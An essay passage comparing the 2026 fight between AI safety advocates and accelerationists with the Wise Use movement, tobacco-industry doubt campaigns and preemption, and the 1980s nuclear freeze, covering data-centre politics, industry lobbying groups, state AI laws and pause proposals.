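Environmentalists won their laws before a strong opposition had organised, so for decades inaction in Congress protected those laws. AI safety advocates have no comparable federal law to protect, so in a deadlock they would have to rely on routes outside Congress. California and New York have already passed laws on advanced AI. The companies' accord with Trump is a voluntary agreement, the type Klyza and Sousa trust least, and they warn that such agreements often produce weak, unenforceable measures.

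### Who would be the loggers of accelerationism

Data centre builders are the people outside the AI companies whose work most obviously depends on rapid AI development. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped new permits for the largest data centres until the state had written rules for them. Thibault reported strong objections from building firms in *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first* (2026). Matthew Aracich, who leads a council of construction unions on Long Island, argued in *Debate data centers on facts, not moratoriums* (2026) that the state already had adequate safeguards and that the order put the island at a competitive disadvantage.

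AI companies noticed this potential ally and, in September 2026, formed a group with unions to work with governments on standards for data centres, according to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026). The group is the closest equivalent so far to the coalition that Arnold assembled in Reno. Like Wise Use, it presents itself as moderate, with the stated aim of creating guardrails rather than abolishing them.

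But loggers needed the same forest to stay open year after year, whereas an electrician who finishes a data centre can wire a hospital next. Construction workers also have no direct interest in most of what accelerationists want. A law requiring safety tests before a model's release would not cancel a building contract. A long pause in training larger models might, because companies would need fewer data centres, so builders have more reason to oppose a pause than audits or licences.

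Unions also represent many people who fear AI. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, explains that unions welcome the construction work but worry that AI will replace other jobs. Reynolds (2026), in *Some Nevada unions love data centers*, found that some unions in Nevada want more data centres and others want a moratorium, although the disagreement had not yet caused a serious split. According to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), blue-collar and white-collar workers are increasingly on opposite sides. The article suggests that construction unions could use the industry's need for them to demand job protection and a share of the profits. A week after the midterms, in Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the organiser Stephen Lerner urged the whole labour movement to join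 the opposition.

Towns that depend on taxes from data centres might be more reliable supporters, because they would resemble Oregon's timber counties. A county that pays its teachers out of a data centre's taxes has a lasting reason to defend the industry. Small businesses that rely on cheap AI could also come to see a reason to defend it. Neither group has yet organised on anything like the scale of Wise Use.

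### Local anger now favours restriction

Local opponents of data centres are much more visible. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) notes that the ballot measures that went against the industry in November 2026 were in ten states and proposed various limits on construction. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, mentions worries about electricity costs, land and local control. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also mentions pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years.

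These votes somewhat exaggerate the opposition, because measures to restrict data centres appear mainly where residents have already organised against one. Still, it is unusual for opponents to win almost everywhere, and the issue also reached statewide races. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and James Talarico proposed ending a tax exemption for data centres that may cost the state $3.3 billion. Both Democrats won, Hinojosa the governorship and Talarico a Senate seat, though they also benefited from a very good year for their party.

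Much of this anger resembles that of Wise Use. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, who said that rural counties in particular understood that politicians were closing schools while "giving billions to data centers". Ranchers in the 1990s similarly complained that distant people made decisions about their land without bearing the consequences. But they blamed environmentalists and the federal government and wanted fewer restrictions, while their counterparts in 2026 want more restrictions and blame technology companies and the officials who help them.

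On present evidence, the AI safety movement has a better chance than accelerationists of combining national money with local grievance, the reverse of the Wise Use case, because its donors could support people who already want to stop construction. But most opponents of data centres want lower bills and quieter neighbourhoods, and a company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power plant or building somewhere else. Since a planned data centre, unlike a forest, can be moved to another state, local bans may change where AI develops more than how fast. If safety donors paid for local groups, accelerationists could also accuse them of hiding behind angry residents, as Helvarg accused the mining companies.

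Local anger could change direction again. Wise Use appeared 24 years after the Wilderness Act, when restrictions on federal land had been spreading for years and the West was losing jobs in timber and mining. AI faces hardly any restrictions yet, so few people have lost work or income because of them. That could change first in New York. If the state's moratorium lasts and builders there lose contracts, AI companies will find them much easier to recruit than they are today.

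## Tobacco control: front groups, doubt and preemption

Wise Use could recruit loggers and ranchers who feared for their livelihoods. Many smokers supported limits on smoking, so tobacco companies had few such allies and relied instead on paid research, paid organisers and friendly legislatures. These methods delayed strong regulation for about forty years after scientists had established that smoking causes lung cancer, but the companies eventually lost. Accelerationism in 2026 is also mainly a lobby with few volunteers, which raises the question of whether its funders use the same methods and could be defeated in the same way.

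### Paying for doubt

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and larger studies confirmed the link in 1950. In 1952 *Reader's Digest*, a leading source of medical news for the public, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". Demand for cigarettes soon fell for the first time since the Depression.

The companies responded in January 1954 with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reports that it ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million readers. The company presidents who signed it promised to put people's health above every other business consideration. They also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the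 public relations executive John W. Hill had convinced them that they would gain more by funding science than by shunning it.

By 1986 the council had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers, who often chose the projects, refused proposals that treated smoking as dangerous or nicotine as addictive. They preferred studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. The grants were also useful in court, where jurors in a 1990 Mississippi trial saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

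This method works because scientists can always learn more. If a study finds that smokers get lung cancer far more often than nonsmokers, a company can ask whether smokers also breathe dirtier air or inherit a higher risk of the disease. Each question sounds reasonable and may take years to answer, and by then the company can pay someone to ask another.

The companies did not fool experts for long. In 1957 a group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded that the evidence against cigarettes was "beyond a reasonable doubt". *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes a 1959 review in which leading statisticians rejected the idea that judgment must wait until all the evidence is in. But the companies needed only enough doubt to reassure smokers and give legislators a reason to wait. In 1965 a cancer doctor was still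 telling Congress to do nothing without "reasonably positive evidence".

### The National Smokers Alliance

By the early 1990s the companies also wanted to show that ordinary people opposed smoking restrictions. In 1993 the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller created the National Smokers Alliance for Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company. Philip Morris provided about $4 million to start it, and tobacco companies kept supplying nearly all its income. The alliance recruited through newspaper advertisements, paid canvassers and a free telephone number, and soon claimed three million members.

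*Big tobacco's dirty tricks* explains that a smokers' rights group gives companies a network they can quickly mobilise against a proposed restriction. A city councillor who receives fifty letters from smokers and bar owners may worry about the next election, but would already expect Philip Morris to oppose limits on smoking. The alliance closed in 1999. Joining had required almost nothing of its members, and they did not keep it going without the companies' money.

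### Moving the decision to the state capital

Nonsmokers' groups won their first important victories in cities and counties, which passed hundreds of rules on smoking in workplaces and restaurants during the 1980s. "We could never win at the local level," said Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist who had turned against the industry. The activists were often the councillors' neighbours, and no company could send a lobbyist to every council meeting in the country.

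Each state has only one legislature, however, and the tobacco companies had allies in it. The companies supported state laws that set a weak standard, such as a nonsmoking section in restaurants, and barred cities from requiring more. Legislators could vote for these laws and call them health measures. Congress had passed a similar compromise in 1965, which required a mild health warning on cigarette packs and barred states from requiring a different one.

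In 1994 Philip Morris led a campaign for California's Proposition 188, which would have replaced strict local smoking ordinances with a weaker statewide rule. The campaign committee called itself Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions. After newspapers and health groups publicised who was funding the campaign, about 70% of voters rejected the measure.

Preemption succeeded in many other states. *A Qualitative Study to Explore Perception of Impacts of Preemption* reports that at its peak in the 1990s, more than 31 states preempted some kind of local tobacco rule. In a 1997 review, Michael Siegel and colleagues warned doctors that preemption was an emerging public health problem. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* compared states as of the end of 2001. Those with preemption had fewer local ordinances, less protection for indoor workers and less support among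 smokers for smoke-free rules. Causation may partly run the other way, since legislators are more likely to preempt local rules where smoking is popular, but the finding about smokers suggests that local rules also help change opinion.

Many health groups came to oppose any bill that contained preemption, even if the rest of it was useful, and some legislatures repealed preemption provisions they had passed. Between the end of 2004 and the end of 2009, the number of states that preempted local smoking rules in government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants fell from 19 to 12. But in March 2018, 23 states still preempted some local tobacco rules. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* (Dobbs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2023) describes state laws that stop cities from setting a higher age for buying tobacco.

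### How the companies lost

The Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health spokesman, endorsed the evidence against smoking in a 1964 report. For the next thirty years, tobacco companies still defeated almost every lawsuit by a sick smoker, usually by arguing that the smoker had freely chosen to smoke. That argument became weaker in 1986, when another Surgeon General's report concluded that smoke also causes disease in nonsmokers, since someone like a waiter in a smoky restaurant had not chosen to smoke.

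The companies' own files then damaged them badly. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A few weeks later Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, received some 4,000 pages that a paralegal had copied from the files of Brown & Williamson, one of the seven. In a 1963 memo, its top lawyer had written that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug".

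That year Mississippi sued the companies to recover what it had spent on treating smokers through Medicaid, and most other states followed. The companies' usual defence, that smokers had chosen to smoke, did not work against a state. Addiction also weakened that defence in suits brought by smokers. An internal industry memo, quoted in *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, had called the claim of addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". The states' lawsuits also forced the companies to hand over millions more pages of documents.

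In late 1997 Philip Morris got a new chief executive, who thought the company was "out of alignment" with society, according to *It doesn’t seem to make sense for a company that sells cigarettes*. The company conceded that cigarettes were addictive under some definitions and promised to stop debating the issue in public. In the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising, and dissolve three industry bodies, including the Council for Tobacco Research. The other four states had already settled separately.

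In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the main tobacco companies had violated racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that the ruling barred them from recreating the dissolved bodies in any form. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco in 2009, nine years after the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not claim that power itself. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law, partly because it could bear the cost of regulation more easily than smaller competitors.

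About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 24% in 1998, 21% in 2009 and roughly 10% in 2024. The rate fell by about as many percentage points per year before the 1998 settlement as after it. The companies therefore delayed regulation and legal responsibility more effectively than they kept people smoking, although the decline might have been much faster without their campaign. Smoking still kills nearly half a million Americans a year, and cigarettes remain legal and profitable.

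The settlement came 41 years after the expert verdict of 1957, and the federal law came 52 years after it. The durable stalemate ended in a defeat that the companies have little chance of reversing. Medical evidence was necessary for that result, but doctors had most of it four decades earlier. In the 1990s, state governments found a way to make the companies pay, and the public could read the companies' internal documents.

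### Doubt about AI

In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum asked whether companies might cast doubt on the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, as tobacco companies had done with the link between smoking and cancer. He distinguished scepticism that aims to understand a risk from political scepticism, which serves another purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He found only hints of political scepticism about superintelligence at the time. Nobody was running advertising campaigns to promote it, and only two of 45 projects to build AI with general intelligence dismissed concerns about its risks.

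Baum nevertheless thought political scepticism would be unusually effective if companies adopted it. Many of the people who understand AI best also build it, whereas doctors outside the tobacco industry had studied smoking. Computer scientists had distrusted grand predictions since earlier AI booms collapsed, so companies could easily find sincere sceptics to quote. Nobody can test whether a superintelligent machine is dangerous without taking the risk of building one.

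Eight years later the advertising campaigns exist, but most of them don't dispute the science. Accelerationist groups talk about jobs and competition with China much more than they deny that AI could be dangerous. Doubt has mattered more in arguments about how much evidence a law requires. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare some of these arguments with a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used on tobacco, acid rain and climate change. They ask readers to match anonymous quotations to the cancer doctor of 1965, a climate sceptic of 1990 and members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, California's vetoed safety bill, in 2024.

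The close similarity between the quotations proves little, because someone with a good reason to wait would use much the same words as someone with a bad one. Casper and colleagues have better evidence of a conflict of interest. A prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not list company ties held by five of its 17 authors. One of the five was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs.

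Yet Li's later work shows that calls for evidence are not always a delaying tactic. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science" and asked Li and other experts for advice. Their work led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which used the history of tobacco to argue that developers should be open about their own risk assessments. California adopted SB 53 three months after the report. The demand for evidence delayed regulation by about a year and probably made it milder, whereas the tobacco companies' research body lasted for 44 years.

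Industry money in universities is a slower form of influence. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and could trace the funding of 33 who had written about the ethics of AI. Of these, 19 had received grants or awards from a large technology company, and 32 had some financial connection to one, such as a past job or a student fellowship. A researcher who hopes for another grant may avoid certain questions even if the company never tells them to.

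Among the computer scientists whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could trace, 52% had received money directly from technology companies, compared with 58% of those who wrote about ethics. The ethics group had only 33 people, so the difference does not show that companies singled out their critics. Abdalla and Abdalla do not accuse the companies of acting deliberately, and point out that only litigation revealed the tobacco companies' intentions. They also admit that they chose the tobacco comparison partly to provoke disgust, because colleagues who heard about the problem in neutral terms became defensive. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) goes further and argues that companies are already manipulating research on digital technologies.

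### Build American AI

The industry's nonprofit, Build American AI, can be compared directly with the National Smokers Alliance. In February 2026 it announced that it had 500,000 "grassroots advocates". They signed petitions and contacted Congress but did not give money, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on advertisements to collect these names, or about a dollar each. The advertisements asked people to leave their contact details to help American companies "beat China". One read "Congress must act now", so someone who wanted stricter rules could easily have signed up by mistake.

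Build American AI's connection to the industry is public. When the group launched in October 2025, the leaders of the super PAC Leading the Future spoke for it, as Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported. Election filings show that Leading the Future had given it $500,000 by the end of that year, and the super PAC must disclose its own donors. The group's staff ties are also easy to trace. Nathan Leamer, who runs it, used to work for Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that one of Leading the Future's two heads co-founded. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found several other former employees of the firm in the same network.

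But the public cannot see who else pays for Build American AI, because it does not have to disclose its donors. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reported that the group had about $50 million in August 2026, when it began a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. The group also reportedly paid social media influencers to praise American AI and warn about China's, in what IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* calls a secret campaign.

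Build American AI openly belongs to an industry network, so on the whole it is an ordinary lobbying group that exaggerates its popular support, rather than a front group. The influencer campaign comes closer to the tobacco model, because people watching a favourite performer may not realise that a political group paid for the opinion. On the safety side, Public First Action also keeps most of its donors private, and it presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech" although the only donor it has disclosed is Anthropic.

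### State AI laws and federal preemption

Of the tobacco industry's methods, accelerationists have copied preemption most closely, though tobacco companies mostly wanted states to overrule cities and accelerationists want Congress to overrule states. State AI laws include California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims, and the governor signed a softened version in December 2025. After the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, accelerationists and their allies tried several other ways to preempt them.

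- November 2025: Republicans in Congress look for another way to preempt state laws, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reports.
- December 2025: Trump orders the Justice Department to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and threatens to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
- March 2026: The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
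- May 2026: Colorado replaces its 2024 AI law with a weaker one after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sue.
- June 2026: Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years.
- July 2026: The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules already override state laws such as Colorado's where they conflict.

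None of these steps had produced a federal statute by December 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law without a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled. Colorado's legislators had their own doubts about the law, but the case suggests that a threat of preemption can work even if its legal basis is weak. New York, however, enacted the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order.

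The effect of preemption depends on the wording of the law. As introduced, the bill by Obernolte and Trahan, now called the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In November 2026 Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. If the federal law required one outside audit a year, for example, California could still require two, while a state with no rule of its own would get the federal one. *State Preemption and Local Tobacco Control* makes the same distinction and notes that preemption can be useful when it guarantees everyone a minimum of protection.

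A uniform national rule is easier to justify for AI than it was for smoking. A smoking ban in one city's restaurants does not affect restaurants elsewhere, but a developer usually releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state can in effect regulate the whole country. But California and New York have passed similar laws, and a company that satisfies one can fairly easily satisfy the other. The argument for uniformity would also be more convincing if its supporters were asking for a strong federal law. When the three-year plan appeared, a safety group objected in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

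States often adopted tobacco rules only after many of their cities had tried them. State AI laws could lead to a federal law in the same way, unless Congress preempts them first. Preemption is less likely with Democrats in control of Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard is possible. The tobacco companies got their preemption laws while state legislatures were friendly and few voters were paying attention. Accelerationists have already missed at least one such opportunity in Congress.

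### Benefits, forecasts and published warnings

Unlike cigarettes, AI has large benefits. Abdalla and Abdalla concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. A smoker who quits gives up a pleasure and gains years of life, but a country that stopped developing AI might lose new medicines. This is a strong objection to using the tobacco comparison to argue for a pause. It is a weaker objection to using it to argue for disclosure rules or safety tests, which would sacrifice far less of that benefit. Tobacco control also relied on measures short of banning cigarettes for adults.

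The evidence also differs. By 1957 researchers had counted thousands of deaths from lung cancer, whereas the gravest harms that AI safety advocates fear have not happened. Casper and colleagues reply that a clean record can mislead, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded on the tenth. They are right that waiting for a catastrophe would be foolish, but the same reasoning could justify restricting almost any new technology. Their argument best supports rules that produce evidence, such as a duty to document tests, because these are useful whether the danger is large or small.

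Many people who doubt the danger from AI are sincere. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can assign a meaningful probability to an AI catastrophe, and they support other kinds of AI regulation. Tobacco had sincere sceptics too. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a pipe smoker, took consulting fees from the industry, but he seems to have sincerely doubted that smoking caused cancer. Hill's strategy was to find such sceptics and publicise their views. A company can therefore exploit a sceptic's doubts even when the sceptic is sincere, and those doubts may still be correct.

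AI companies also publish warnings about their own products, which tobacco companies refused to do for decades. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that AI poses a risk of extinction. Because executives have already acknowledged this risk in public, leaked files are less likely to cause the same shock as the tobacco industry's did. Baum suggested that a company might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation. OpenAI's president is among the largest donors to a network that fights state safety laws, though he has not signed a tobacco-style denial.

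Internal files could still matter if they showed that a company had hidden a specific test result or ignored a danger to its customers. Lawsuits are the most likely way to obtain them. In October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT is dangerous for young users. Hashim and Irwin reported that the states had modelled the suit on an earlier consumer protection case against Meta. The suit concerns injuries to children, not the loss of control over AI, but the tobacco suits also began with a narrower question, the cost of medical care, and ended up exposing much more. OpenAI's public warnings could count against it in such a case, because they make it hard for the company to claim that it knew of no danger. But OpenAI could also cite them as proof that users knew the risk, as tobacco companies did for years with the warning on the pack.

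## The nuclear freeze: a government opponent and partial concessions

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s had the government itself as its main opponent, whereas tobacco companies had needed legislators to protect them from their critics. Ronald Reagan's administration ran the weapons programme that the campaign wanted to stop, and it could also open arms talks that made stopping the programme seem less urgent. The campaign grew within three years into one of the largest in American history, but it had disappeared from public view by the end of the decade. AI safety advocates also face a White House that mostly sides with their opponents. Since September 2026, both the White House and the leading AI companies have offered them part of what they want.

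### A demand that fitted on a ballot

In the late 1970s, American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. In December 1979, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the demand covered both countries. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, proposed a mutual halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each country able to check that the other had stopped. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, Forsberg said she wanted a goal that was "simple, effective and bilateral".

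A freeze would have left both arsenals as they were. Forsberg thought they were roughly equal, so both sides could stop there and still deter an attack, and deep cuts could follow. A freeze would also have blocked a new generation of very accurate missiles, which many experts feared because a country that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack has a reason to fire them early.

The *Call* attracted little notice until western Massachusetts voted on the idea in November 1980. Organisers there had begun work in January. One of them recalls in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that they first called their proposal a moratorium, then decided "freeze" was a better word. The proposal passed in 59 of 62 towns on the day Reagan was elected president.

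In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On 12 June, a crowd estimated at between 750,000 (Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, a textbook chapter) and nearly a million (Wittner) rallied for it in New York. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the electorate. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the other places. In five polls in 1983, an average of 72% of Americans supported the freeze and 20% opposed it.

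Reagan had unintentionally helped the campaign, because his officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) gave his administration "ironic credit" for the revolt. Frustrated experts also helped. In *How to Save the World*, a 2024 paper on nuclear protest, Meyer argues that specialists usually leave the public out of nuclear policy and appeal to the public when they have lost the argument inside government. Nate Soares and other AI safety insiders did something similar when they began speaking at rallies.

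The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and approved one by 278 to 149 in May 1983.

### Peace through strength

Some of the opposition was older than the freeze. In 1978 the American Security Council, a private group that favoured a larger military, set up the Coalition for Peace Through Strength, mainly to fight an arms treaty that President Jimmy Carter was negotiating. According to a sympathetic history quoted in SourceWatch's *National Coalition for Peace through Strength*, the effort included 257 members of Congress, nearly half the total. The coalition asked Congress to adopt eight principles as national policy, including military superiority over the Soviet Union and a refusal to sign any arms agreement that left the United States inferior. The freeze accepted equality, so it was incompatible with these principles.

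In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution. Later that month Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed a milder alternative, a freeze "at equal and sharply reduced levels", which Reagan endorsed. It was useful to him because the United States could keep building nuclear weapons until it had negotiated the reductions with the Soviet Union. Senators could therefore tell voters that they supported a freeze without voting to halt the buildup.

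Barlow's *A Freeze Makes No Sense*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that a freeze would lock in critical Soviet advantages and that reductions would be better. This objection was reasonable in Europe, where the Soviet Union had already deployed hundreds of new medium-range missiles and NATO's response was not due until late 1983. It was weaker when applied to the two countries' entire arsenals, because the United States was ahead in bombers and in warheads on submarines.

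The White House also ran its own campaign. To regain control of the debate, it created an interdepartmental body, which *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* identifies as the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. Robert McFarlane, who led it, told Wittner that he had sent officials from the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies around the country to speak against the freeze. Private opponents of the freeze offered help. Reagan's presidential library holds a copy of the Counter Freeze Committee's *Nuclear Freeze Lobby Scandal*, though this does not prove that anyone acted on it.

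In November 1982 Reagan said that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign, and cited two *Reader's Digest* articles. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed the campaign. Accelerationists use a similar tactic when they call AI safety a paid influence campaign, but the safety camp does have very rich donors. Despite the attacks, the freeze won almost everywhere it was on the ballot.

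### How the campaign lost its urgency

Reagan had more success when he used language similar to his critics'. In April 1982 he began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and he told protesters against nuclear war that he was with them. In June his negotiators opened talks with the Soviet Union on reducing long-range weapons.

Congress also responded without imposing a freeze. In December 1982 it refused to fund initial production of the MX, a large new missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway's *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major American weapons programme, but noted that Congress had only held up the money. Congress released funds for the missile in May 1983, after Reagan promised more flexibility in the arms talks. The House had passed its freeze resolution earlier that month, which let members support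 both the freeze and the missile.

The resolution was weaker than the *Call*. Washington County Heritage's *Nuclear Freeze* quotes it as seeking a "mutual and verifiable freeze on and reductions in nuclear weapons". Under an amendment, the freeze would lapse if negotiators failed to achieve reductions in the time they had set. *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, a news story from that week, reports that American Catholic bishops had just voted 238 to 9 for a letter urging a halt to the arms race. The letter was closer to Forsberg's demand than the resolution was. The Senate, where Republicans had a majority, rejected the freeze that autumn.

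In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to shoot down missiles in flight, and said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Freeze supporters had offered people a way out of living under nuclear threat, and Reagan now offered one that required no agreement with Moscow. To answer him, activists had to explain why the shield would probably fail, which was much harder to put in a slogan than a call for a freeze. Some AI executives now make a comparable promise. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that companies would create technology to make AI safer as well as more capable, and saw no conflict between the two.

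In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform. Reagan made a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union that January, met its foreign minister in September and won 49 states in November. Press coverage of the freeze campaign had already fallen sharply, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group. It had lasted about seven years from Forsberg's *Call*, too short a time for its contest with Reagan to count as a durable stalemate.

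Meyer attributes the decline to how governments respond. People stop protesting when officials seem able to manage a problem, even if they have not solved it. If the council in the earlier example promised to discuss the school street with the county, many parents would stop coming to meetings, though the cars would still pass every morning. Protest faded after the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but the two countries then moved testing underground and carried out more tests than before.

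Wittner gives more weight to ordinary defeat in the Senate and the election, and to the loss of press attention. The two explanations are hard to separate because the concessions and the defeats came in the same two years. But public support barely changed between 1982 and 1983, so a turn in public opinion against the freeze does not explain why the campaign faded. Most Americans still wanted a freeze and also voted for a president who opposed it.

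### Who ended the arms race

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles. Both countries made large cuts in long-range weapons in the 1990s, and neither has carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992. Wittner concludes that the movement largely succeeded. Meyer argues in a 1999 essay, "How the Cold War Was Really Won", which he summarises in his 2024 paper, that protest pushed Reagan back to arms control, and that this gave Gorbachev room to pursue reforms that ended the Cold War.

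Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up with forcing Moscow to negotiate, arguing that the Soviet economy could not keep pace with American spending, especially on SDI. The historian Archie Brown gives most of the credit to Gorbachev, whose ideas differed greatly from those of his predecessors. If the build-up had been enough, those predecessors should have made similar offers, since it was well under way before Gorbachev took office in 1985.

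Wittner's best evidence of the movement's influence is a remark Reagan made privately to his secretary of state, George Shultz, in the autumn of 1983. Reagan said that if things got "hotter and hotter" he might propose to Moscow the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Shultz reported this in his memoirs, although officials rarely credit protesters. Gorbachev also met leaders of Western peace groups and said that their ideas had influenced him. But Reagan had long disliked nuclear weapons, and a frightening military exercise that November may have affected him as much as the protests did.

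The movement probably helped persuade Reagan to negotiate, but a treaty also required a Soviet leader willing to sign one. The United States was still fitting new missiles to its submarines in the early 1990s, so Wittner goes too far in saying that both countries had stopped deploying nuclear weapons by then. The movement's influence also declined as it lost members. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

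Nine countries still have about 12,000 nuclear weapons, and few people protest against them. Meyer describes a march in August 2023 to a weapons plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, just after the release of a hit film about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Photographs show a couple of dozen marchers, and the federal government did not visibly respond. A danger can therefore remain grave for decades after the mass movement against it has disappeared. If officials satisfied the AI safety movement with partial measures, the movement might not return when the danger grew.

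### From a freeze to a pause

AI safety advocates have made two well-known proposals for a halt, both organised by the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group. A letter of March 2023 asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. A statement of October 2025 asked for a ban on developing superintelligence. The table compares them with the freeze and with a proposal that OpenAI made in November 2026.

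| Proposal | What would stop | Who would have to agree | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze (1980) | Testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons | The United States and the Soviet Union | Indefinitely, with reductions to follow |
| Pause letter (2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All key developers, or governments in their place | At least six months |
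| Superintelligence statement (2025) | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| OpenAI's limits (2026) | Progress past each capability threshold | The leading AI laboratories | Until a laboratory shows adequate safeguards |

The 2025 statement is closest to the freeze in style. It is very short, and its signatories ranged from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. But a list of famous names may have less influence than it once did. Meyer thinks a Nobel laureate's support carried more weight in the early 1960s than it does now.

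Forsberg's proposal also had a practical advantage, because missiles are fairly easy to count. Silos take a long time to build and are visible from space, and radar can track test flights. Negotiators expected warhead production to be harder to verify, since it happens inside ordinary-looking factories.

The chips that train AI are fairly easy to trace, because only a few factories can make the best ones and a large training project needs so many that the building uses as much electricity as a city. But chips, unlike missiles, have more than one purpose. The same ones can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, so an inspector would have to learn what they were computing, and companies and governments would want to keep much of that secret. Someone could also copy a finished model, since it is just a file.

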